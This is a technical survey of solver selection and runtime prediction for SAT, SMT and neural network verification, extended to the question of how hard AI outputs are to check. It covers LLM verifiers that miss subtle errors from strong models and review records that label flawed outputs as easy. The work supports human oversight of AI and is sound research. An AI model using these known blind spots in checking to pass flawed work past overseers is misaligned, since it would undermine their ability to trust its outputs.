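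Xu and colleagues also compared SATzilla with the best of its own seven solvers on formulas from earlier competitions. SATzilla's times included pre-solving and computing features. On random formulas, it was more than three times as fast on average. It took about 45 per cent less time on handmade formulas, and was about 23 per cent faster on industrial ones, where the solver Eureka was already a good choice for most formulas. On the mixture of all three, SATzilla averaged 159 seconds, compared with 389 for March_dl04.

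After 2007 the team trained models to predict each solver's competition score instead of its running time. This made it safe to include local search solvers, which never finish on an unsatisfiable formula. They have no running time there to train a model on, but they do have a score, which is zero. SATzilla again won five medals in 2009. Leyton-Brown and colleagues report that in the 2012 SAT Challenge it came first in three of the four categories it was eligible for and second in the other.

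### Choosing without predicting times

By 2012 SATzilla had switched from predicting running times to cost-sensitive classification, which predicts the better solver directly and treats some mistakes as worse than others. *GraSS* (Zhang, Ghose and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. For each pair of solvers, a random forest predicts which will be faster, and each training instance is weighted by the difference between their times. With seven solvers there are 21 pairs, so 21 forests each vote for one solver, and SATzilla runs the solver with the most votes.

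In the example with solvers A and B, the four instances have weights of 490, 770, 580 and 860. A wrong choice on the third adds 580 seconds to the total, or 145 seconds to the average, which is the difference between the selector's 170 and the virtual best's 25. With two solvers, minimizing the weighted error is therefore the same as minimizing the time lost to bad choices. An unweighted classifier would count a mistake that wastes one second the same as a mistake that wastes an hour.

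The change shows that a selector needs little information about actual running times. If a model's forecasts for A and B were all exactly ten times too low, the selector would still pick the faster solver every time and match the virtual best, although the model would have an RMSE of 1.0. An overseer who used the same forecasts as time limits would stop every check before it finished. An error of only 10 per cent can reverse the order of two solvers that take 100 and 105 seconds, but picking the slower one adds just five seconds.

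Leyton-Brown and colleagues similarly report that their ridge regression models were usually accurate enough to separate fast runs from slow ones on the mixture of competition formulas, despite an RMSE of about 1.0. SATzilla's medals in 2003 and 2007 are therefore good evidence that its forecasts put solvers in roughly the right order, but weak evidence that the predicted times were right. The 2012 results provide no evidence about predicted times.

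### Nearest neighbours and familiar formulas

If ranking is enough, a much simpler program might do as well. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, Marić and Janičić, 2011) describes one that finds the nine training formulas most similar to a new formula and runs whichever solver did best on those nine. It has no pre-solvers, no runtime models and no separate versions for different kinds of formula. Its solver-selection code is about 100 lines long.

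The program compares formulas on 29 features that take an average of 0.45 seconds to compute. If a feature has values x and y in two formulas, the distance on that feature is |x − y| / (√(xy) + 1), and the program adds up these distances. Because of the division, the distance depends roughly on the relative difference between the values. Formulas with 100 and 200 clauses are 0.70 apart on that feature, while formulas with 10,000 and 10,100 clauses are only 0.01 apart. To judge which solver did best, the program adds up each solver's times on the nine neighbours and counts a timeout as ten times the cutoff, a common rule called PAR10.

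Nikolić and colleagues tested the program on all 1,143 formulas from the 2009 SAT competition, using SATzilla's 13 solvers and published training data. They compared it with SATzilla and with MXC08, the best single solver on the training formulas. Because competitions reuse some old formulas, the researchers also gave results for the 894 that had not appeared in earlier events. The table shows how many formulas each method solved.

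| Method | All formulas | All new | New random | New handmade | New industrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXC08 | 355 | 243 | 84 | 77 | 82 |
| SATzilla | 635 | 513 | 375 | 68 | 70 |
| Nine neighbours | 692 | 553 | 390 | 83 | 80 |
| Virtual best | 816 | 659 | 454 | 115 | 90 |

On the full set, the simple selector closed 73 per cent of the gap in formulas solved and SATzilla closed 61 per cent. On new formulas, the simple selector solved 310 more than MXC08, but 306 of those were random formulas, on which MXC08 was very weak. A program that only recognized random formulas and sent them to a solver designed for them might have achieved much of that gain.

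On new industrial formulas, MXC08 alone did better than both selectors. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that these formulas probably differed from the training set, another case of distribution shift. Their results on repeated formulas support this. A version of their program that used only the nearest neighbour solved 80 of the 84 repeated industrial formulas that any of the 13 solvers could solve, while MXC08 solved 65. The nearest neighbour of a repeated formula is the formula itself, so the program only had to look up which solver had been fastest. On new industrial formulas, the same version solved 80 and MXC08 solved 82.

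An overseer's checks on successive revisions of one design may be like the repeated formulas, because each check closely resembles some earlier ones. When a producer starts to deliver a different kind of output, these results don't show that a selector would beat the best single solver.

### Shared data and newer selectors

Comparing selectors used to require running every solver on every instance, which could take months of processor time. ASlib, a library that Bischl and colleagues published in 2016, contains instance features and recorded solver times for SAT, the travelling salesperson problem and other problems, so anyone can test a selector without running a solver. Two competitions between selectors, in 2015 and 2017, used data in this form. A pairwise voting method of the kind SATzilla had adopted in 2012 won the first, the ICON challenge, according to Stoll and colleagues.

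GraSS, the selector that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a graph neural network instead of summary features. They tested it with seven recent solvers on 78,727 verification queries, which compare industrial circuits before and after an optimization step, and on 2,088 formulas from past SAT competitions.

GraSS had the lowest average solver time on both sets, although it was not the best at picking the fastest solver. On the competition formulas it picked the fastest only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a nearest-neighbour selector, but its mistakes wasted less time. Zhang and colleagues had trained it to minimize the time lost, an aim similar to that of SATzilla's weighted votes.

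Their averages exclude the time to compute features, which they list separately. Including it changes the comparison. All figures in the table are average seconds per formula.

| Method | Circuits, solver only | Circuits, with features | Competition, solver only | Competition, with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single solver | 382.8 | 382.8 | 250.9 | 250.9 |
| SATzilla 2007 | 346.5 | 353.3 | 227.6 | 263.6 |
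| SATzilla 2012 | 344.3 | 352.9 | 222.1 | 416.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 353.2 | 359.7 | 227.1 | 268.4 |
| GraSS | 341.5 | 342.8 | 220.3 | 254.1 |

Every selector in the table still beats the best single solver on the circuit formulas, where GraSS saves about 10 per cent, but none does on the competition formulas. This comparison is partly unfair to SATzilla, because Zhang and colleagues removed its pre-solvers, and at least one of the seven solvers could finish more than a third of the competition formulas within a second. Feature times also depend on how the files are stored. Still, a selector's measurements have to take less time than its choices save, and the margin is now small.

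Stoll and colleagues count feature time and use PAR10 in their own tests of selectors. The table shows the closed gap for three ways of using the expert features with random forests. Pairwise regression predicts how much faster one solver in each pair will be and adds up the differences. Pairwise voting predicts only which of the two will be faster. Direct classification picks one of their eleven solvers in a single step.

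| Method | Small formulas | Small and medium | Full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise regression | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise voting | −0.26 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Direct classification | −0.44 | −0.43 | −0.05 |

On small formulas, voting, the approach that won the ICON challenge, did worse than always running the single best solver. Choosing well may not require predicting exact times, but predicting the size of the difference between two solvers evidently helps. According to Stoll and colleagues, selection helped more on the full collection because it includes harder formulas. Computing features takes a smaller share of the total time on these, and several solvers often time out, so finding one that succeeds makes a large difference. Their graph neural networks could handle only the small formulas, on which the best network closed 0.48 of the gap.

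Selectors have recently done well on other hard problems. The maximum clique problem is to find the largest group of nodes in a network that are all connected to one another. *Instance-Aware Algorithm Selection for Maximum Clique via a Dual-Channel Graph Neural Architecture* (2025) reports a selector that ran 8.27 times as fast as the single best solver, which averaged about 200 seconds. On one family of structured networks, it reduced the share of timeouts from 29 per cent to 5 per cent. For the travelling salesperson problem, *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) reports a selector that closed 73 per cent of the gap in solution quality with a time budget of 10 seconds and 66 per cent with 60 seconds.

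The gap between the single best and virtual best solvers has also become a standard measure in neighbouring fields. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (2026) describes its use in research on choosing an encoding, where the program selects how to translate a problem into clauses rather than which solver to run.

Kissat, a single solver, won all the main tracks of the SAT competition in 2024, according to *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025). This does not show whether a good selector would have beaten it, because organizers can exclude programs that bundle other teams' solvers, and a track with such a rule compares only individual solvers. Entry rules also affected SATzilla. In 2007 its general version solved more formulas across the three categories combined than any other solver, but it could run only as a demonstration because one of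 its components did not have public source code.

### Hopeless instances and hostile ones

Winning on formulas that other people chose is strong evidence that selection can save time. But the competitions never scored selectors on predicting which runs would end without an answer, which an overseer may want to know before starting a check. All 13 of SATzilla's solvers failed on the same 327 of the 1,143 formulas from 2009 within the 1,500-second cutoff. Every selector fails on these formulas whichever solver it picks, so the closed gap does not measure whether it can recognize them. A selector that only ranks solvers cannot recognize them, because it ranks one solver first even when all 13 will time out.

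The competitions also did not test whether forecasts were calibrated, so a selector could win a gold medal with badly calibrated probabilities or without producing any. If a forecaster is calibrated and gives each of 100 checks a 90 per cent chance of finishing before the cutoff, about 90 of them will finish in time.

Nobody designed the competition formulas to defeat a particular portfolio. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) describes an automated search for small formulas that four quite different solvers all solve slowly: Kissat, CryptoMiniSat, the look-ahead solver march, and a version of CaDiCaL that exploits symmetry. The best formula it found took march 1.36 seconds and the other three between 2.1 and 13.1 seconds. These times are short by competition standards, but even the fastest solver took more than 130 times as long as on a typical formula drawn under the same conditions. A perfect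 selector choosing among these four solvers would still have needed 1.36 seconds.

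## Predicting timeouts in program and neural network verification

Hutter and colleagues included two sets of real verification queries in their tests of runtime prediction, one from hardware model checking at IBM, which checks whether a circuit can ever reach a forbidden state, and one from software verification. The table shows the RMSE of a random forest on unseen formulas, first using only the numbers of variables and clauses, then all the features that are quick to compute, then every feature. In the average times, a timeout is counted as one hour.

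| Solver and formulas | Average time (s) | Size only | Quick features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear, hardware | 1,004 | 1.18 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Spear, software | 60 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| MiniSat, hardware | 834 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| MiniSat, software | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| CryptoMiniSat, hardware | 1,178 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| CryptoMiniSat, software | 486 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

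Spear is a solver that does very well on both the hardware and software sets when tuned. Forecasts of its running time were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4 on hardware and 2.2 on software. On the hardware formulas, the quick features took 11 seconds on average to compute, which is short compared with a 15-minute run. Forecasts from size alone would have been wrong by a factor of 15 on those formulas.

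The team also varied Spear's settings, which control things like how it picks variables and how often it restarts. They ran 1,000 random combinations of settings on one formula from each set, with a limit of 300 seconds, and predicted the times for combinations held out of training. The RMSE was 0.28 for the hardware formula and 0.36 for the software one, lower than the roughly 0.5 that Leyton-Brown and colleagues reported when both the formulas and the settings were new.

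These are SAT formulas, though, and a complete SAT solver would eventually finish every one of them. Most program verification today uses more expressive queries, which a solver isn't guaranteed to finish.

### From a program to an SMT query

In a language such as Dafny or F*, a programmer writes code and a specification of what each procedure must do. The verifier turns each procedure into a query for an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which is roughly a SAT solver with added procedures for reasoning about integers, arrays and other data.

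Suppose a procedure returns the larger of two integers x and y, and its specification requires the result r to be at least as large as both. The query combines a description of the code (r equals x if x ≥ y and equals y otherwise) with the negated specification (r < x or r < y). The SAT part treats each comparison as a true-or-false variable and proposes a combination, such as x ≥ y, r = x and r < y. The arithmetic part rejects it because r would be both at least y and less than y. The SAT part then adds a clause that excludes this combination and proposes another. Every combination fails, so the query is unsatisfiable and the procedure meets its specification.

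Real queries also contain axioms about the language and about other procedures, many of them in the form "for every list s, ...". The solver has to choose which lists to apply such an axiom to, and there may be infinitely many. No algorithm can settle all queries of this kind, so an SMT solver may run forever on a correct program or return "unknown". Because some of these queries have no finite running time, it makes more sense to predict the chance of a proof within the time limit.

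### Proofs that fail after a change of name

Developers of verified software had long complained that a proof could stop working after they renamed a variable or moved a procedure. In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They collected 17,043 queries from six verified systems, including a security hypervisor and a key-value store. For each query they made 60 variants by reordering its assertions, 60 by renaming its symbols and 60 by changing the solver's random seed. None of these changes affects what the query means.

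They gave each run 60 seconds. A query counted as stable if statistical tests showed that at least 95 per cent of its variants succeeded, and as unsolvable if they showed that fewer than 5 per cent did. It counted as unstable if its success rate fell in between, or if the three kinds of change gave conflicting results. The team made an exception where the successful runs averaged 48 seconds or more, because the time limit might then explain the failures.

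With the newest version of Z3, the solver that most of these systems were written for, 2.6 per cent of the queries were unstable. The share reached 5.0 per cent in one version of the hypervisor. When the team raised the time limit to 150 seconds for two of the projects, fewer queries were unsolvable but about as many were unstable.

Unstable queries are only a few per cent of the total, but most of the other queries succeed easily. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with a slightly newer Z3, reports 15,110 stable queries and 545 unstable ones in five of the six projects. The remaining 600 or so were either unsolvable or ones the tests could not classify. Unstable queries therefore made up nearly half of those on which an overseer could not rely on getting a proof, which are the queries a timeout predictor has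 to identify.

Instability limits any such predictor, much as a solver's random choices limit forecasts of running time. Suppose 60 per cent of a query's variants succeed. Features that count symbols or measure how assertions connect have the same values for every variant. The best yes-or-no prediction from these features will therefore be wrong for 40 per cent of the variants, and only a predicted probability can be correct. Estimating that probability for one query takes many runs, since even 60 variants leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

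The problem is worse for harder queries. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran two leading solvers, Z3 and cvc5, on 60,000 reordered queries with a 20-minute limit. The queries came from the 2025 SMT competition and from two kinds of tool that search programs for errors, bounded model checkers and symbolic execution engines. In random samples, between 0 and 9 per cent of queries were unstable, depending on the source and the solver. Among queries chosen because at least one solver had timed out on them, the highest share was 29 per cent, for Z3 on model-checking queries. Even when every variant finished, the spread of running times relative to their mean grew with the mean. A predictor is therefore least reliable for slow checks, where a forecast would help an overseer most.

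### Where the instability comes from

Part of the instability comes from small details of the solver. Zhou and colleagues found 285 queries that were stable under a 2019 version of Z3 and unstable under one from 2020. They searched the 1,453 edits between the two versions for the one that made each query unstable. Two short edits, which both changed the order in which Z3 sorts the parts of an "or", accounted for 192 of the 285. Z3's developers had independently identified the same two edits and have since merged a fix. A predictor trained on one version of a solver may therefore need new training data after a routine update.

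Irrelevant material in the query contributes more to instability. When an SMT solver proves a query unsatisfiable, it can report a core, the subset of assertions from which it derived the contradiction. In the 2024 study, a typical query contained thousands of assertions, and the core omitted between 96 and 99.9 per cent of them, depending on the project. Running the cores in place of the full queries made 78 per cent of the unstable queries stable, and 99.5 per cent of the stable ones stayed stable.

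The core is available only after a proof, so the team built a tool, Shake, that estimates which axioms matter. It starts from the symbols in the statement to be proved, selects the axioms that share a symbol with it, adds those axioms' symbols to its list and repeats. Axioms selected in later rounds are more distant from the statement and probably less relevant, so Shake removes the most distant ones. This reduced instability by 29 per cent on Z3 and 41 per cent on cvc5.

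The same finding suggests why features designed for SAT might work poorly here. Two procedures from one project can share nearly all their axioms, so statistics computed over the whole query will be almost identical even if one proof is trivial and the other hopeless. Features computed only from axioms near the goal, which Shake's ranking already identifies, would avoid this problem.

Another approach is to rewrite every query into a standard form before the solver receives it, so that renamed or reordered versions become the same text. A perfect standard form is hard to compute, but *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) describes an algorithm that Evans and colleagues say works well in most cases. This makes the running time repeatable, which helps a predictor, but the standard version of a query may be one of its slow ones.

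An overseer can also exploit instability. A proof of any variant proves the original, so if 40 per cent of variants succeed, trying five different ones gives a 92 per cent chance of at least one proof. Evans and colleagues found queries that took nearly 16 minutes in their original form and almost no time in their fastest variant. For an unstable query, several short runs on reordered copies are likely to be a better use of time than one long run.

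Stability also depends heavily on how the queries are written. The developers of vWasm, a sandboxing compiler among the six systems, switched off the solver's non-linear arithmetic, used few "for every" statements and chose by hand when the solver should apply them. Only 4 of their 1,755 queries were unstable. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, produces mostly stable queries without such exceptional effort. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports that all 363 queries from one Verus project and 99 per cent of 1,472 from another were stable. A producer of AI-written code could follow the same practices to make its proofs more reliable and easier to forecast.

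### Choosing a solver or a verifier

Selectors like SATzilla also exist for SMT. MachSMT, which Scott, Niemetz and colleagues published in 2021, trains empirical hardness models on counts of the constructs in a query and ranks the available solvers by predicted time. Leeson, Dwyer and Filieri's *Sibyl* (2023) uses a graph neural network to choose the solver.

A selector can gain more when the solvers' strengths differ from query to query. On the hard symbolic execution queries that Evans and colleagues tested, Z3 solved 99 per cent of the variants in an average of 11 seconds, while cvc5 solved 12 per cent, so a selector could do almost no better than always using Z3. A selector has even less to gain on queries from Dafny and F*, because these tools write them in a form that only Z3 accepts. Even after Zhou and colleagues converted one project's queries, cvc5 solved only about 14 per cent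 of them.

Some software verifiers run several analyses in turn, each with a fixed slot of time. One analysis might track the values of variables, and the next might track whether chosen conditions on them hold. An analysis that won't finish in time wastes its whole slot. *Timeout Prediction for Software Analyses*, a 2023 talk, describes a classifier that predicts whether an analysis will finish on a given program, using the program's text and measurements from the start of the run. If it predicts a timeout, the verifier stops the analysis and moves on to the next.

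### Small changes to a neural network's input

For neural networks, the usual query is whether any small change to an input would alter the output. If a network labels an image as a stop sign, for example, the overseer might ask whether changing each pixel by at most 1 per cent could produce a different label. A change that does so reveals a flaw, and a proof that none exists certifies the network only for images that close to the original.

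Most of the difficulty comes from the network's neurons. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A toy network with a single input x might compute

y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

with the label unchanged as long as y is positive. Let x vary between −1 and 1. Each ReLU then lies between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation that treats them separately gives a lower bound on y of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which proves nothing.

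Branch and bound splits the problem at x = 0. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU is zero and y = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. If x is negative, the first ReLU is zero and y = 1.5 + x, which is also at least 0.5. Both halves are safe, so the network is too. In a real network, the bound on a half is often still inconclusive, so the verifier has to split that half again on another neuron. With k neurons that could be on or off, there can be up to 2ᵏ cases.

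The search ends when the verifier proves every remaining case safe, finds a counterexample or runs out of time (*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, 2025). That paper's method first explores the cases that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, to find one sooner. A better order helps little if the network is safe, as with unsatisfiable formulas.

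### Stopping a hopeless run

The running time of neural network verifiers has proved difficult to predict precisely. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) therefore predict only whether a run will time out. They designed features for branch-and-bound queries, trained timeout models on them, and used the models early in each run to stop it if it seemed bound to time out. This cut total running time by an average of 64 per cent compared with the standard procedure, and the verifier still certified a comparable number of instances.

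A saving of this size is plausible because runs that time out take so long. Suppose that 70 of 100 queries finish in one minute on average and the other 30 reach a cutoff of ten minutes. The total is 370 minutes, of which the timeouts take 300. A predictor that stops each of those 30 runs after two minutes reduces the total to 130 minutes, a saving of 65 per cent.

The predictor's mistakes cannot lead the overseer to accept a flawed network as safe. A stopped run returns no verdict, just as a timeout does, so wrongly stopping a run loses a result that the overseer would otherwise have had. The acceptable number of lost results depends on how valuable each one is. If a run has a 10 per cent chance of finishing and up to eight minutes left, continuing with runs like it takes up to 80 minutes of computing for each extra result. That might be worthwhile for the overseer of a safety-critical controller,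 but would not be for someone comparing thousands of experimental networks.

*Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification* (Kareem, 2023) applies SATzilla's idea of choosing a solver for each instance to verifiers that express the query as a mixed integer program.

### Networks trained to be easy to check

A producer can also make the query easier by training the network differently. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues penalized neurons that could switch between on and off, and encouraged the network to have many weights equal to zero. If a neuron's input stays between 1 and 3 for every permitted change to the image, for example, the neuron is always on and the verifier never has to split on it. Sparse weights alone made some previously intractable queries tractable, and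 the penalty made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster.

Later work on certified training included the verifier's bound in the training objective itself. Gowal and colleagues (2018) computed the range of values that each layer could take and trained the network to give the right label even at the worst end of the final range. In the toy example, such training would raise the bound from −0.5 to above zero, so the verifier would not have to split. It usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

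Such training can guarantee a limit on solving time, so there is no need to predict it. If only ten neurons can switch, branch and bound needs at most 1,024 final cases, or 2,047 subproblems in total. If each subproblem takes a tenth of a second, the check will finish within three and a half minutes. An overseer can count these neurons before the search starts, without trusting the producer's account of how it trained the network.

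### Training data from every check

Each formal query that an overseer runs provides a new example for training or auditing the predictor. Unlike most other kinds of checking, this requires no human judge, because the computer records the running time and the verdict.

Early stopping makes these records incomplete, because nobody learns whether a stopped run would have finished. The overseer can correct for this by letting a random sample of the runs marked for stopping continue to the cutoff. If 50 such runs continue and none finishes, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 6 per cent of the predictor's stops are mistaken. The sample also supplies training examples that early stopping would otherwise exclude from the predictor's data.

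Predictions based on running times alone can also be misleading. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested software verifiers on programs that implement neural networks, with a limit of 900 seconds. Correct verdicts were spread fairly evenly over the whole period, but nearly all the wrong ones came within the first few seconds. Almost a third of the inconclusive results also came that early, because many verifiers rejected the program. A model trained only on times would classify these queries as easy. The overseer therefore has to record whether each verdict was right as well as how long it took. Checking a verdict is simplest when the verifier supplies a certificate.

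## Can the effort of checking an AI output be predicted?

An overseer is more likely to receive a report, a change to a program or a proof in ordinary prose than a formal query, and a person or another AI system has to read and judge it. This kind of check can fail in other ways besides running out of time.

| Outcome | What happens | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A formal checker reaches its cutoff without an answer | A running time of at least the cutoff |
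| Undecided review | A reviewer uses up the time available and still cannot tell whether the output is sound | Hours, comments and delays, some of which have other causes |
| Wrong verdict | A reviewer reaches a confident decision that is mistaken | An ordinary review, often a quick one |

An empirical hardness model needs a label for every training example, which in SAT is the solver's running time. Timeouts provide such a label and undecided reviews provide a rough one, but a review that reaches the wrong verdict doesn't show how long a correct check would have taken. Suppose a reviewer accepts two reports after ten minutes each, and one of them contains a serious error. Both are recorded as ten-minute checks, so a model trained on these records will predict that outputs like the flawed one are easy to check, especially if their errors are convincing.

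This missing label is the main difference from SAT. A satisfying assignment or a proof lets anyone confirm a solver's answer, so a short running time means that the instance was easy for that solver. Even a run stopped at the cutoff gives a correct lower bound on the running time, which methods for censored data can use. But if a reviewer spent ten minutes on a flawed report, that time gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on how long a proper check would take.

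An overseer can still get labels for wrong verdicts, but each one takes extra work. The overseer can, for example, test reviewers on problems with known answers, plant errors in sound outputs, or have specialists re-check a random sample of accepted outputs in depth. If 2 per cent of accepted outputs are wrong, finding 100 of them by re-checking takes about 5,000 in-depth checks. By comparison, Nudelman and colleagues labelled their first 20,000 formulas with a month of processor time.

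### Language models as checkers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured wrong verdicts directly, using problems with known answers: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language. Fifteen language models, the largest open one with 72 billion parameters, each tried every problem 64 times. The same models then acted as verifiers. Each verifier was given a problem and one proposed solution, but not the answer key. It wrote out its reasoning and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". For each problem, the researchers picked eight of each model's solutions to check, half of them correct where possible.

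They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of all attempts that succeeded, averaged over the models. Verifiers accepted correct solutions more often on easy problems than on hard ones. But difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong solutions. Verifiers probably reject correct solutions because they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own solution is sometimes wrong. On hard problems, the team found such a mistake in 39 per cent of these rejections.

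The strength of the model that wrote the solution mattered much more for catching errors. In mathematics, one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models are more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

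This can greatly affect how much an overseer gains from checking. Suppose the verifier also accepts 95 per cent of correct solutions. If the weak producer is wrong half the time, checking halves the error rate, to about 25 per cent of the solutions that pass. If the strong producer is wrong 20 per cent of the time, 18 per cent of the solutions that pass are still wrong.

On problems of medium difficulty, the verifier's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve them, but on hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

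These results suggest that forecasting a problem's difficulty would help an overseer anticipate false alarms but not false acceptances. The producer's strength predicts false acceptances, but it is the same for all of that producer's outputs, so an overseer cannot use it to decide which of them need more attention. The models studied are also much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. Newer producers probably make subtler errors and newer verifiers probably catch more of them, and the study provides no way to tell which effect is larger.

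### Predicting whether the answer is right

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used a method much closer to an empirical hardness model. They wrote 18 scales for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or volume of work, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. A 19th number measured how hard the answer is to guess, since multiple-choice answers are easier to guess. They then trained a random forest for each of 15 language models to predict from these 19 numbers whether the model would answer a question correctly.

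The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The forests averaged 0.84 on unseen questions of familiar kinds, 0.81 when whole tasks were held out, and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were held out. On new benchmarks, their probabilities were still off by only about 4 percentage points on average. The SAT studies of prediction accuracy did not hold out whole families of formulas.

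The forests are trained on whether the model succeeded, which the researchers could observe because every benchmark has an answer key. They therefore predict which outputs are likely to be wrong, not how much effort it takes to check them. A language model might usually fail to factor a large number, but anyone can check its answer by multiplying. A historian might need days to check its account of the causes of a war, even if such accounts are usually right.

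The same method might predict when a verifier will be wrong if it were trained on whether the verifier judged correctly instead of whether the model answered correctly. Experiments like those in *Variation in Verification* already produce such labels. However, the predictor would have learned only from questions with known answers, and an overseer mostly needs help with outputs whose correct answer nobody knows.

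### Review effort in software projects

Software projects keep unusually good records of human checking. A developer or an AI agent submits a change as a pull request, reviewers comment on it, and someone merges it into the program or closes it.

In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) built what appears to be the closest equivalent yet to a hardness model for AI outputs. They collected 33,707 pull requests by AI agents from 2,807 public projects and counted the reviews and comments on each. They labelled those with the highest counts, about a fifth of the training set, "high cost". They then trained a model made up of many decision trees to identify these from information available at submission, including the number of lines and files changed, the types of file, the length of the description and whether it contained a plan.

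Trained on the earliest 80 per cent of the requests and tested on the rest, the model reached an AUC of 0.96. An overseer who examined the fifth of requests with the highest predicted effort would have found 69 per cent of the high-effort ones. Much of this accuracy came from size, since the number of changed lines alone gave an AUC of 0.93. On projects absent from the training data, however, size alone gave only 0.65, while the full model reached 0.83. The other features therefore matter most on unfamiliar projects, where size is a poor guide to effort, as it is to running time in SAT.

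The label is a poor measure of checking effort because more than a quarter of the requests were merged within a minute of submission, too soon for a careful review unless someone had reviewed the code beforehand. These requests are labelled as easy to check whether or not the code was right. The model also missed a group of small, harmless-looking changes that stalled because the agent could not respond to a reviewer's subjective feedback.

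Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, used the same public collection but also included requests by people, with less encouraging results. They predicted the number of comments and the time until merging. R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) was 0.20 for comments and 0.12 for time. An R² of 0.12 means that typical errors are only about 6 per cent smaller than those from always guessing the average.

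The two results are compatible because picking out the busiest fifth of requests is easier than predicting an exact count, and the time until merging includes waiting. A change that sits in a queue for three days and then gets five minutes of attention counts as a three-day check. SAT researchers avoid this problem by measuring processor time, and an overseer could likewise record how long reviewers spend reading.

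Pansuriya and colleagues also describe predicting acceptance as feasible, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.958. But always predicting "accepted" would score 0.957, because 92 per cent of the requests were accepted. The AUC of 0.68 better indicates how little the features helped to predict acceptance.

Even a good record of effort can change in meaning. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI. By the end of the study, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship. The number of requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The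 table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89 | 68 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 21 |
| Human approval without comment | about 50 | about 50 |
| Automated AI review | about 19 | about 84 |

The drop in comments in these records came from overloaded reviewers, a form of distribution shift in the checker rather than the outputs. AI-authored requests were larger than others, with a median of 66 changed lines compared with 41. When He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, AI-authored ones took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to merging. A predictor trained on comment counts would wrongly indicate that the code had become easier to check.

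The company's records contain only weak signs of wrong verdicts. The share of requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that such counts miss defects nobody has noticed.

A full hardness model for AI outputs would predict how long a competent check will take, whether it will reach a decision and whether that decision will be right. Nobody appears to have built one, though unpublished work may exist. When an AI output comes with a formal query, timeout predictors for solvers and neural network verifiers can already make some of these predictions. For other outputs, existing models predict recorded review activity or the producer's chance of success.

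### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant. Some came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, much as it can check a DRAT or LRAT proof that a formula is unsatisfiable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version at the end of November.

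The clearest errors were found quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three in less than 24 hours. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers, and the company revised another 14. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the mistakes, but Infobae says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

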